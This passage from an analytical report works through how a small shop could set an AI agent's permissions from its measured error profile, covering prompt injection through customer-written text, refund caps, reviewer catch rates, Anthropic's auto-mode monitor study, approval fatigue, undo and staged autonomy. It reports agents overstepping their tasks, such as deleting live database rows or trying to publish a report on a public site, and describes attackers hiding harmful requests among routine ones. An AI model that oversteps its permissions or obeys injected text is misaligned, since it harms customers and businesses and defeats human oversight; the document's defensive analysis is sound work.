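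An agent that only merges records can still read text from outsiders, because the database stores customers' delivery notes and gift messages. An attacker could leave instructions in a delivery note in March, and the agent could read them during a clean-up in April. The shop therefore has to track who wrote each piece of text, not just where it is stored. Even a name field can hold a sentence, so software should reject entries that are too long or contain unexpected characters.

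Refunds are harder because an honest request and a dishonest one can look the same. The shop could handle them in two sessions. In the first, the agent reads the message and fills in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. In the second, a fresh copy of the agent sees only the form and decides whether to pay. A manipulated agent could still enter a false reason, but it couldn't pass on the attacker's instructions. A free-text summary wouldn't give this protection because it could include them.

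The Rule of Two treats a $50 refund and a $50,000 refund alike, and an agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. For instance, an agent that reads strangers' messages and sends emails could send out scams even if it has no private data. Any right an outsider can influence therefore still needs a limit, such as the daily refund cap, low enough that the shop could afford the losses however often attacks succeed.

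The rate is still useful for comparing agents, and the shop could limit attempts by sending a customer to a clerk after three refused claims. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is about 1.5%, compared with 39% for 100 attempts. The limit would discourage casual fraud, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who had practised elsewhere.

### Whether attackers are the main danger

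A shop owner might object that these precautions address the wrong problem. In the ROGUE-AI collection, 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real harm involved no attacker. Willison himself told *The Economist* in September 2025 that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection. Splitting an agent's work into separate sessions also takes effort that could go into backups and clearer policies.

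The objection is right that limits on combinations don't replace protection against accidents. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, which auto mode blocked. No attacker was involved, and an agent working only with trusted material could have made the same mistake while satisfying the Rule of Two. Meta says its rule is not sufficient protection against agents' mistakes.

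But past incidents reflect the permissions that agents had at the time. A thief gains little from an agent that can only draft replies. Once thousands of shops let agents pay refunds or read customer lists, a single working attack becomes worth much more, and the attacker can reuse it. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing prompt injection tools aimed at AI agents. That shows interest rather than large losses, but a shop that waits for the losses to appear in incident reports may be attacked first.

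How much weight to give attackers depends on who can reach the agent and what they could gain. An agent that merges records using only fixed-format fields gives outsiders little opportunity, so the shop can set its permissions mainly by the accidents it is likely to have. The agent that answers customers reads messages from anyone. Its track record with honest customers justifies letting it handle their questions, but not letting the same session read every order and send data anywhere.

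## What approval, review and undo can catch

Many of the safeguards suggested so far rely on a clerk to approve the agent's riskier actions, but a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading stops nothing. An approval step lowers risk only by its catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops before they take effect:

Residual rate = rate of harmful actions × (1 − catch rate)

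Once in 10,000 tasks, Agent B makes an edit that would corrupt the database. If a reviewer catches half of these edits, one corruption gets through in every 20,000 tasks. The table shows B's expected loss at several catch rates. These figures include about $100 for B's ordinary errors but not the cost of the reviewer's time.

| Catch rate | Corruptions that get through | Expected loss per 1,000 tasks |
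|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 tasks | $10,100 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 tasks | $5,100 |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 tasks | $1,100 |
| 96% | 1 in 250,000 tasks | $500 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10 million tasks | $110 |

Agent A also loses $500 per 1,000 tasks, so a reviewer has to catch 96% of B's corruptions just to make the two agents equally costly.

### Measuring the catch rate

A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many harmful actions the reviewer catches. A clerk who approves every edit B makes is right about corruption 99.99% of the time but catches none of it. The shop therefore has to measure the share of harmful actions that review catches.

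It also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, because a reviewer who blocks everything has a perfect catch rate. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when harm is rare. Suppose an automatic check blocks 89% of B's corruptions and 0.4% of B's harmless actions. Over 10,000 tasks, it blocks about 40 harmless actions and, on average, 0.9 corruptions. A clerk who reviews the blocked actions would see about 45 false alarms for each corruption, and might get used to overruling the check.

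The shop can measure the catch rate by planting harmful edits among the real ones and making sure the planted edits never take effect. Waiting for B to corrupt the database would take too long. If a clerk catches all of 75 planted edits, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the clerk's catch rate is at least 96%. Showing a rate of 99.9% would take 3,000 tests without a miss, which is practical for software but probably not for a clerk.

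Reviewers can fail together, just as agents can. Two reviewers who each catch 90% of harmful edits let 1% through if their misses are independent, but 10% if they both miss the same ones.

### Anthropic's test of human approval

Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command. In auto mode, a language model does most of this checking instead. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

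In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of human approval and auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

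Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

The results also show that a second check can add little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of these, so combining the two checks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16.

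Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

### What Anthropic's results leave open

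Anthropic was reporting on its own product in an article that explained why it would make auto mode the default. Auto mode has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The test may also have been easy for auto mode, which compares each command with what the user asked for, because the inserted dangerous commands may have had little to do with the task. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used or how it chose when to insert them. The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

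The comparison of real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often severe harm happens in ordinary use.

In an earlier test, in March 2026, Anthropic ran auto mode on 52 real cases of overreach from its employees' sessions, and auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed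 to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found that auto mode missed far more when requests didn't make clear what was allowed, partly because it didn't check file edits inside a project.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice can make sense despite the 13.6% result, because someone reviewing one important change may be much more careful than someone answering their sixtieth prompt of the day.

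### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less scrutiny as they accumulate. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that people do look closely at some requests, although plans also contain more to disagree with.

People can do much better than 13.6% in other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds supervising a simulated assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Most of them (88%) let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some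 of these approvals may have been sensible, since people can welcome help they didn't ask for, so the 59.6% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figure.

Fewer prompts didn't improve the participants' decisions. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach. A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreach that these rules sent to them. A "never" rule stopped every action it covered, but participants chose it only 16 times.

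Reviewing every action can be less safe than reviewing only the riskiest ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes for 25 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. With 125 difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only the 64% that software rated riskiest. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so a shop can't use it to work out how many requests its own clerk can handle. It does show how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful request among dozens of routine ones.

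Even an alert reviewer needs enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the facts needed to judge an action sometimes lie outside it. A clerk who sees a $45 refund can't tell that it is the second half of a $90 one unless the prompt shows the earlier payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts make clear what an action will do and whether anyone can reverse it. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. So software shouldn't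 treat 50 quick approvals as a reason to stop asking.

### When an agent should ask

Since each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, an agent should ask only when the answer is worth the cost. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong and L the loss if it is. Acting without asking costs p × L on average. If the reviewer catches every error, asking costs only the reviewer's time, a. The agent should therefore ask when:

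p × L > a

Suppose asking a clerk to approve a refund costs $1 of the clerk's time, and a wrong refund loses the full amount. The agent should ask about a $40 refund if the chance that it is wrong is above 2.5%, and about a $400 refund if that chance is above 0.25%.

A reviewer who catches a share c of errors prevents an average loss of c × p × L, so the rule becomes to ask only when that amount exceeds a, the cost of asking. B's corruptions cost an average of $10 a task, so a perfect reviewer would be well worth $1 a task. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would prevent $1.36 of loss, which still exceeds that cost, but one who catches 5% would prevent only 50 cents. In that case, the shop needs a better safeguard or should withhold the permission, rather than let B edit the database unchecked.

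The rule is a simple version of one in Horvitz (1999). *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* compares the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. Horvitz's program, LookOut, estimated the probability that a user reading an email would want to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high, it opened the calendar. If it was moderate, the program asked the user, and otherwise it did nothing. Similarly, if a deletion is probably wrong, the shop's agent should drop it rather than take up the clerk's time.

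On a long task, an early mistake can spoil all the later steps, so the timing of checks matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for scheduling checks to minimise the expected time spent on checking, finding errors and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, checks during the task reduced average completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. The method assumes that a check reveals any error, but in a preliminary study, participants overlooked an existing error in five of 40 trials.

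### Whether the agent knows when to ask

The rule for asking needs a separate estimate of p for each action, so it depends on the agent's discrimination, or how well its confidence separates right actions from wrong ones. Suppose two agents each get 5% of $40 refunds wrong, and a clerk who catches every error costs $1 per request:

| Agent's confidence | What it asks about, per 1,000 refunds | Total cost |
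|---|---|---|
| 95% on every refund | All 1,000 | $1,000 for asking |
| 80% on 200 refunds and 98.75% on the other 800 | The 200 doubtful ones | $200 for asking and $400 for ten missed errors |

Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can limit its questions to the doubtful refunds. If the first agent instead asked about 200 refunds at random, the clerk would catch only 10 of its 50 errors, and the total cost would be $1,800.

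Real agents' confidence can be a poor guide to whether their work is correct. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) found that one agent's stated confidence on difficult programming tasks had a discrimination score of 0.598, little better than guessing. A second model, which read each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct, scored 0.825. On three sets of tasks, sending the less trusted half of the agents' work for review raised accuracy on the rest by 5 to 16 percentage points. The method works only for errors that a reader could detect from the request and the proposed action, so it couldn't reveal that a customer's kettle was never cracked.

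An agent can be accurate without its confidence being useful. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested models that make decisions in the video game Doom. Five of them had accuracies between 54% and 60%, but their discrimination scores, which measure how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. The higher the score, the more it helped to pass a model's least confident 30% of decisions, rather than a random 30%, to a reasoning model. The highest-scoring model's confidence distinguished the kinds of situation it handled badly, but not the wrong answers within each kind. With an agent like that, a shop could get much the same benefit by requiring approval for the kinds of task the agent handles badly, whatever its confidence.

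Training may make an agent's confidence a better predictor of failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports that training raised a small agent's discrimination between success and failure from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 on recorded runs in three simulated environments.

An agent's reported confidence is least dependable for rare, severe errors. The shop can't easily check an agent's claim that a risk is 1 in 100,000, and an attacker who controls the agent could make it report high confidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Microsoft's position, which is to send an action to a person if it is either uncertain or high in impact. The impact condition doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, so software outside the agent can recognise a bulk deletion and require approval every time.

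### When undo does more than approval

Before approving an action, a reviewer has to predict what it will do. With undo, they can see the result before deciding whether to reverse it, which is much easier when a command is hard to interpret. Undo also takes no reviewer time when an action turns out well.

Undo's catch rate is the share of harmful actions that someone notices in time and can fully reverse. Suppose the shop keeps a backup that agent B can't reach, restoring it costs $4,000, and someone notices 95% of corruptions before the last clean copy expires. The average cost of a corruption falls from $100,000 to $8,800, so corruptions cost $880 per 1,000 tasks. If the shop instead relied on a reviewer who catches 13.6% of corruptions, they would cost $8,640 per 1,000 tasks, plus $1,000 for the reviewer's time.

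In the file incidents that Zhong and colleagues studied, being unable to undo the harm seems to have been a bigger problem than slow detection. Where the reports gave the relevant details, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable. Public reports probably underrepresent harm that nobody noticed, so a shop shouldn't assume it would spot errors as quickly.

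Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command did and return to an earlier state. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user, who could reject them but would first have to notice what was wrong.

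A delay works similarly for actions that affect something outside the shop's files. The shop might hold refunds for a day so that it can notice a sudden rise in the total and cancel them before they are paid. This only helps if someone checks, and it makes customers wait longer for their money. Drafts are closer to ordinary approval. They show the clerk the exact reply, not just a request to send one, but a clerk who sends 200 drafts a day may stop reading them.

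The undo history also needs protection from the agent. Programmers often rely on Git, which records earlier versions of a project, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it stores this history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Git also leaves out files the user has set it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones.

For irreversible actions, such as disclosing customers' addresses, the shop has to refuse permission or check beforehand. YoloFS combines undo with checking beforehand. It lets the agent change files provisionally, but asks the user before the agent reads sensitive ones. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

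## Matching each permission to the error profile

Approval and undo are only two of the controls a shop can attach to a permission. Which control it needs depends on how the agent fails:

| What the profile shows | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rare failure would cost more than the shop could bear | Remove the action or cap its value | Tests can seldom prove that the failure is rare enough, but a cap works at any failure rate |
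| Small errors are common | Let the agent act, then check a sample and correct the errors | Checking every action can cost more than the errors do, but unnoticed errors accumulate |
| The agent does more than users ask | Narrow the records, files and accounts it can reach | The agent may treat the extra step as part of its job, so repeating the rule may not stop it |
| Copies fail together | Cap what all the copies can do in total | Every copy can stay within its own limit while the total ruins the company |
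| Outsiders can manipulate the agent | Split its rights between separate sessions | Many attacks need several rights at once, and an attacker can retry until one works |
| The agent's confidence doesn't reveal its errors | Require approval for fixed kinds of action | The agent can't pick out the cases that need a person, so a rule has to |

A control that suits one kind of failure may do nothing about another. If a clerk checks one refund in ten, the shop will soon learn that its agent misreads the returns policy, but a fraudster who tricks the agent will have the money before anyone looks. The shop should first set limits to guard against severe failures and manipulation, because those limits have to hold even if the agent never fails in a test. It can then use measured error rates to decide how much checking the remaining actions need.

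Companies already use some of these controls. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes a payroll agent at the data privacy company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Another company, Stability Solutions, gives its internal agents as much information as possible, but its first agent for outsiders gets only curated data, and employees vet incoming messages before the agent sees them. Neither case study reports how often the agents fail, so they show that the controls are practical but not how well they work.

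### The shop agent's four rights

Suppose the shop has tested its agent on past cases, has $80,000 in reserve, and each check by a clerk costs $1. The figures below are invented to show how the shop could reach each decision. For comparison, a simpler policy would grant the agent any permission it uses correctly at least 95% of the time.

**Reading orders.** The agent finds the right order 98% of the time. In 3% of test conversations, it also opened other customers' orders, and testers could deliberately make it do so. Leaked data can't be recalled, so the gateway should return only the logged-in customer's orders, and only until the conversation closes. With that limit, neither overreach nor manipulation can expose anyone else's order, so the agent needs no approval to read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a similar example of an overly broad permission, a calendar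 bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of just the user's.

**Sending replies.** The agent sends 1,000 replies a month, and 80 contain an error. In 78 of them, the error is something like a wrong delivery date, which costs $2 to fix. In the other two, the agent promises a customer something the shop doesn't owe, which costs $50 on average. The shop may have to honour such promises. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 Canadian ruling that held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

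These errors cost $256 a month in total. Having a clerk read every reply would cost $1,000 and still miss some errors, so the shop should let the agent send replies itself, but only to the customer who is writing. A clerk can read a random sample of 100 replies a month. If a new error starts to affect 5% of replies, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one. It would probably miss the two costly promises, so software should also hold any reply that offers money or goods for the clerk to check. If that adds 30 checks a month, the arrangement costs less than $400 a month.

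**Issuing refunds.** The agent decides 200 claims a month, averaging $40 each, and wrongly pays 3% of them. A clerk who reviews a claim catches two thirds of these errors. Each check costs $1 and prevents an average loss of two cents per dollar claimed, so it is worthwhile only for claims above $50. The agent's confidence doesn't help in choosing which claims to check, because its discrimination score of 0.55 is barely better than guessing. Any refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above $50 should therefore require a clerk's approval, however confident the agent is.

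That leaves the agent to pay about 160 small claims a month by itself, averaging $25 each, for a total of about $133 a day. Testers who were allowed repeated attempts got it to pay a false claim in 12 of 40 scenarios, so the shop should assume that a determined fraudster will succeed. The shop can limit refunds to the original card and cap them at $300 a day, after which a clerk takes over. The cap should apply to all copies of the agent combined, since a faulty price list would cause errors in every copy. Even if every refund the agent paid were wrong, the shop would lose at most $9,000 in a 30-day month.

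The agent edits the database 300 times a month, mostly to merge duplicate records and change addresses. It made three errors in 3,000 test edits, so it is 99.9% accurate. Two of the errors were wrong addresses. The third was a merge command that overwrote the whole customer table, which would cost the shop $100,000 and bankrupt it. At that rate, the agent would overwrite the table about once every ten months, for an expected loss of $10,000 a month. Because this estimate is based on only one such error, the true rate could be nearly five times as high.

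The shop should give the agent a tool that changes only the address of the customer who is writing and keeps the old address on file. A thief who has got into a customer's account could use the tool to redirect a parcel, so software should confirm each change with the customer before any open order ships. A clerk can do the merges for about $400 a month.

| Right | Accuracy | Policy based on accuracy | Decision based on the profile |
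|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | 98% | Grant | Grant for the logged-in customer's orders |
| Send replies | 92% | Refuse | Grant, with a monthly sample and a hold on offers |
| Issue refunds | 97% | Grant | Grant up to $50 per order and $300 a day |
| Edit the database | 99.9% | Grant | Grant for one customer's address; refuse merges and deletions |

The accuracy policy is too strict about replies and too lenient about merging records. It bars the agent from sending replies, although its errors there do little harm, and allows it to merge records because the one error that matters is rare. The shop could set a separate accuracy threshold for each permission, such as 90% for replies and 99.99% for edits. That would lead to better decisions here, but it still wouldn't account for how severe the errors are.

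If a protected backup cut the cost of a failure to $4,000, the expected loss from merges would fall to $400 a month, the same as the cost of the clerk's time. The shop might then reasonably let the agent merge records.

### What published proposals take into account

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes basing permissions on both the task and the agent's record. For routine tasks that are reversible and not critical, Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permissions if it had, for example, a current safety certificate or a high enough reputation score. For critical tasks, such as those in healthcare, an agent would get access only for the immediate task, and sometimes only with a person's approval. Agents with little reputation would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions.

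Reputation is the weakest part of this design. The framework defines it as an agent's public record, which, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can improve by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. An agent that wipes the customer table once in 3,000 edits would also have an excellent score until the first time it did so. One of their alternatives, a portfolio of credentials for specific skills, is better than a single score. Good performance on replies would then not entitle the shop's agent to merge records. But a credential for merging would still need to include how severe the agent's failures were.

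They also recommend delegating only work whose results someone can verify, and dividing a task further if its results are too hard to check. This is a useful addition to the shop's method, because a script can confirm that a merge left the right number of records, but nothing in the shop's data shows whether a kettle was cracked. The paper proposes this framework but includes no experiment showing that it makes agents safer.

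Princeton University's response to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that had asked for advice on securing agents, comes closest to using an error profile. In it, Rabanser and four colleagues propose minimum scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which an agent would have to meet before moving from isolated tests to real work. A chatbot that handles money would need higher scores for consistency and safety than an internal research assistant.

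The response doesn't specify the minimum scores, but it requests guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent agency, on matching them to particular uses. It also proposes applying the thresholds to the agent as a whole. The shop's agent might then fail because of its merges even though it could safely answer customers, so the shop would do better to apply the thresholds to each permission.

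The response also accepts lower reliability where a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks might then be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working without review. Accepting lower reliability is reasonable only if the reviewer catches most errors, which the testers in Anthropic's approval study did not.

A third approach is to predict what the user would allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant should share in a range of situations. They built a model that predicts a person's choices from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people. Its accuracy was 85.1% overall, 94.4% for high-confidence predictions, and 66.9% when it had no earlier answers from the person.

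This could spare people many prompts, and it suits questions that are mainly about taste, such as whether an assistant may share a birthday. But the predictions don't account for how the assistant fails. People may be happy to share a card number with an assistant because they don't know how easily an outsider could extract it, and Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little access. The model's accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't separate wrong refusals, which only lead to one more prompt, from wrong disclosures, which can't be undone. That score alone isn't a good reason to let the model decide about medical records.

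### What governments ask for

Government guidance published in 2026 mostly asks organisations to assess risk levels rather than measure an agent's error profile. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person's approval where an error would have serious consequences. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The guidance also recommends extensive testing and trust scores that fall when an agent behaves oddly. But it doesn't make any permission conditional on a measured failure rate, and it warns that gaps in current tests can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

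For actions with moderate stakes, the guidance suggests approval by several agents. If those agents share a model, they may all approve the same mistake, so the shop would first need to know how often they are wrong together.

IMDA's framework separates impact from likelihood. Impact factors include access to sensitive data, the right to change records and whether anyone can reverse the changes. Likelihood factors include the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. These factors all describe the job and the system around the agent, so two agents that fail in very different ways would get the same rating if they did the same job in the same setting. The framework does recommend testing agents before deployment for correct tool use, compliance with policy and robustness. It also treats the process as iterative, so an organisation could tighten the limits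 after a bad result.

The framework's example of Dayos, a business automation company, shows what a risk level can miss. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The first group includes password resets, which Dayos rates as low in severity and fully reversible. That rating makes sense when an honest employee makes the request. But if someone can trick the agent into resetting a colleague's password, changing it back won't undo what the intruder did in the meantime. Dayos may have other identity checks, but its three criteria don't cover manipulation.

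In the United States, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems, among other subjects. Overlays adapt a general catalogue of security controls to a particular use, and NIST organises these by type of AI system. Academic proposals often use risk levels. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure, with managing financial accounts in the second-highest tier and drafting text for a person to review in the lowest.

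An organisation can assign risk levels before it has any data about an agent, so they are a sensible way to decide which rights need close study. The shop could tell from the task alone that merging records was riskier than answering questions. But it needed test results to learn that its agent's common errors in replies did little harm, and that the agent's confidence couldn't be used to choose which refunds to check.

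### Whether a sandbox makes profiles unnecessary

A security engineer might say that the shop doesn't need these measurements. If it grants the agent only the narrowest rights and runs it in a sandbox, where its actions can't affect anything outside, the agent's failures won't matter. IMDA similarly prefers fixed limits in software to instructions that a model might not follow. Terminal 3's payroll agent never receives salaries or bank details, so it can't leak them, whatever its error profile.

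The engineer is right about some permissions. The shop would have made the same decision on reading orders without testing the agent, because the gateway made both overreach and manipulation harmless. Whoever sets an agent's permissions should look for limits like the gateway's first, then test the agent only on permissions that can still cause harm in their narrowest useful form.

But a refund issued in a sandbox never reaches the customer. The agent's work eventually has to take effect, and someone has to decide how much to allow and with what checks. Terminal 3's agent also validates expense claims, and it could approve a false one that stayed within every limit. Whether a person should check those claims depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much each error costs. The safest place to find out is also a sandbox.

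### What a profile costs

A small shop can't repeat Princeton University's study, which involved more than 500 benchmark runs, each covering many tasks, but it doesn't need to, because it has only one agent to assess and can test it on its own records. It could run the agent five times on each of 200 past cases where it knows the right answer. At 20 cents a run, the 1,000 runs would cost $200. The shop would also need some time to prepare the cases and examine the failures. Two hundred cases are enough to measure an 8% error rate to within about four percentage points. The repeats also show whether the agent fails on the same cases each time, and whether its confidence helps predict when it is right.

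Rare disasters are much more expensive to measure. Letting the agent merge records would save $400 a month, which would be worthwhile only if the agent wiped the customer table less than once in 75,000 edits. By the rule of three, showing this would take 225,000 test edits without a disaster, at a cost of $45,000. The same money would pay the clerk to do the merges for more than nine years, so the shop should skip the test and not let the agent merge records.

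The same reasoning applies to manipulation, because skilled attackers are expensive to hire and their failure would prove little about the next attacker. In general, if the shop can't afford to measure a failure, it should apply the control it would choose if a test had gone badly. This makes the agent less useful than it might be, but saves the cost of the test.

Some tasks don't justify even a $200 test. Tomašev and colleagues propose a "complexity floor" for delegation. Short, predictable and unimportant tasks below this floor would skip the delegation process because the overhead would exceed their value. Suggesting subject lines for the shop's newsletter is probably one of these tasks.

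### When the configuration changes

An error profile applies only to the configuration tested, which may change within weeks. Princeton University's response therefore recommends repeating the tests regularly, and IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance which changes should trigger a review.

Changing an agent's model is a serious problem for permissions that depend on a measured error rate. The shop lets its agent send replies unchecked because 92% are correct and nearly all the errors do little harm. After the change, the shop no longer knows whether this is true. It could have a clerk check drafts again for a few days while it reruns the 200 cases.

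The problem is much smaller for limits that software enforces. The $300 daily total, the restriction to the customer's own orders and the ban on merges protect the shop just as well after a model update, even if the new model is worse. A change to the tools or the gateway could break these limits, so the shop should test them separately by attempting actions they are meant to block.

A supplier may also update its model without telling anyone. The shop can ask for a fixed version, or rerun 40 past cases each week for $8. A sample that small wouldn't reveal a rare disaster, but it would usually show if the error rate for replies had risen from 8% to 25%.

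## Widening and withdrawing permissions over time

A new agent has no track record, so a shop might use staged autonomy, which means starting the agent with narrow permissions, widening them as evidence comes in, and narrowing them again if it does badly. Learner drivers and junior doctors gain their rights in much the same way, but unlike them, an agent can become a different system overnight if its supplier replaces the model.

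### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines its five levels by the user's role. For a complaint about a cracked kettle, they might look like this:

| Level | The clerk's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk handles the complaint and asks the agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a reply while the clerk works out the refund, and the clerk can take over at any time |
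| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the complaint but asks for the clerk's advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the clerk can only read the log or switch it off |

The paper also proposes autonomy certificates. An independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it works at that level and no higher, and the body would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

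The shop could learn from such a certificate how much supervision an agent is designed to have, but not how much harm it might do. The paper suggests finding an agent's level by first testing it alone, then adding a little more human help in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. If that rate were 95%, agent B would count as level 5 because it completes 99% of its tasks alone, even though it occasionally corrupts the database.

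### Promotion by correction rate

The five levels come without rules for moving between them, but *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) supplies some. Its agent has a separate tier for each skill, so writing good replies wouldn't allow it to merge records. The agent starts by observing people at work. In the next tier, it writes drafts that a person reviews, and these have no outside effect. It then produces work that takes effect once a person approves it. In the top tier, it acts alone while software monitors it.

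A person's authorisation is enough to move the agent from observing to drafting. Later promotions depend on the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window W that a person had to correct:

ρ(W) = corrected outputs in W / all outputs in W

The agent moves up a tier only if it meets these conditions:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
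3. If a validated automatic scorer is available, a required share of the outputs reach a minimum quality score.
4. A person records their approval of the promotion.

Suppose each window is 100 replies and the limit is 5%. If a clerk corrects 12, 9, 7 and then 5 replies in successive windows, the agent meets the first two conditions after the fourth window.

Software lowers the agent's tier, without needing approval, when the correction rate passes a second limit or when the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar. To regain the tier, the agent has to meet all the conditions again, including a new approval. This asymmetry is sensible because an undeserved promotion could do far more harm than an unnecessary demotion, which takes up some of a clerk's time.

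Under the formula, an agent that needed no corrections three windows ago can't be promoted, because it can't improve on that rate. A shop could fix this by waiving the first condition for agents already well below the limit.

A more serious problem is that every correction counts the same, however severe the error. The shop's agent overwrote the customer table about once in 3,000 edits, so it has a 97% chance of completing a window of 100 edits without overwriting it. If it did overwrite the table, the correction rate for that window might be only 1%, which is probably too low to trigger a demotion. The person who approves promotions would have to consider severity.

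Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can also mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend planting known errors to find out. This problem is probably worse in the top tier, where people step in only for exceptions and so correct fewer outputs whether or not the agent has improved.

The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. One model wrote answers and another scored them on six qualities. When the topics changed, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step fell to 0.770. Switching to a different way of producing answers restored the average. The pilot illustrates why software should track each quality separately. It didn't test promotion or demotion, so it provides no evidence that the tiers prevent harm.

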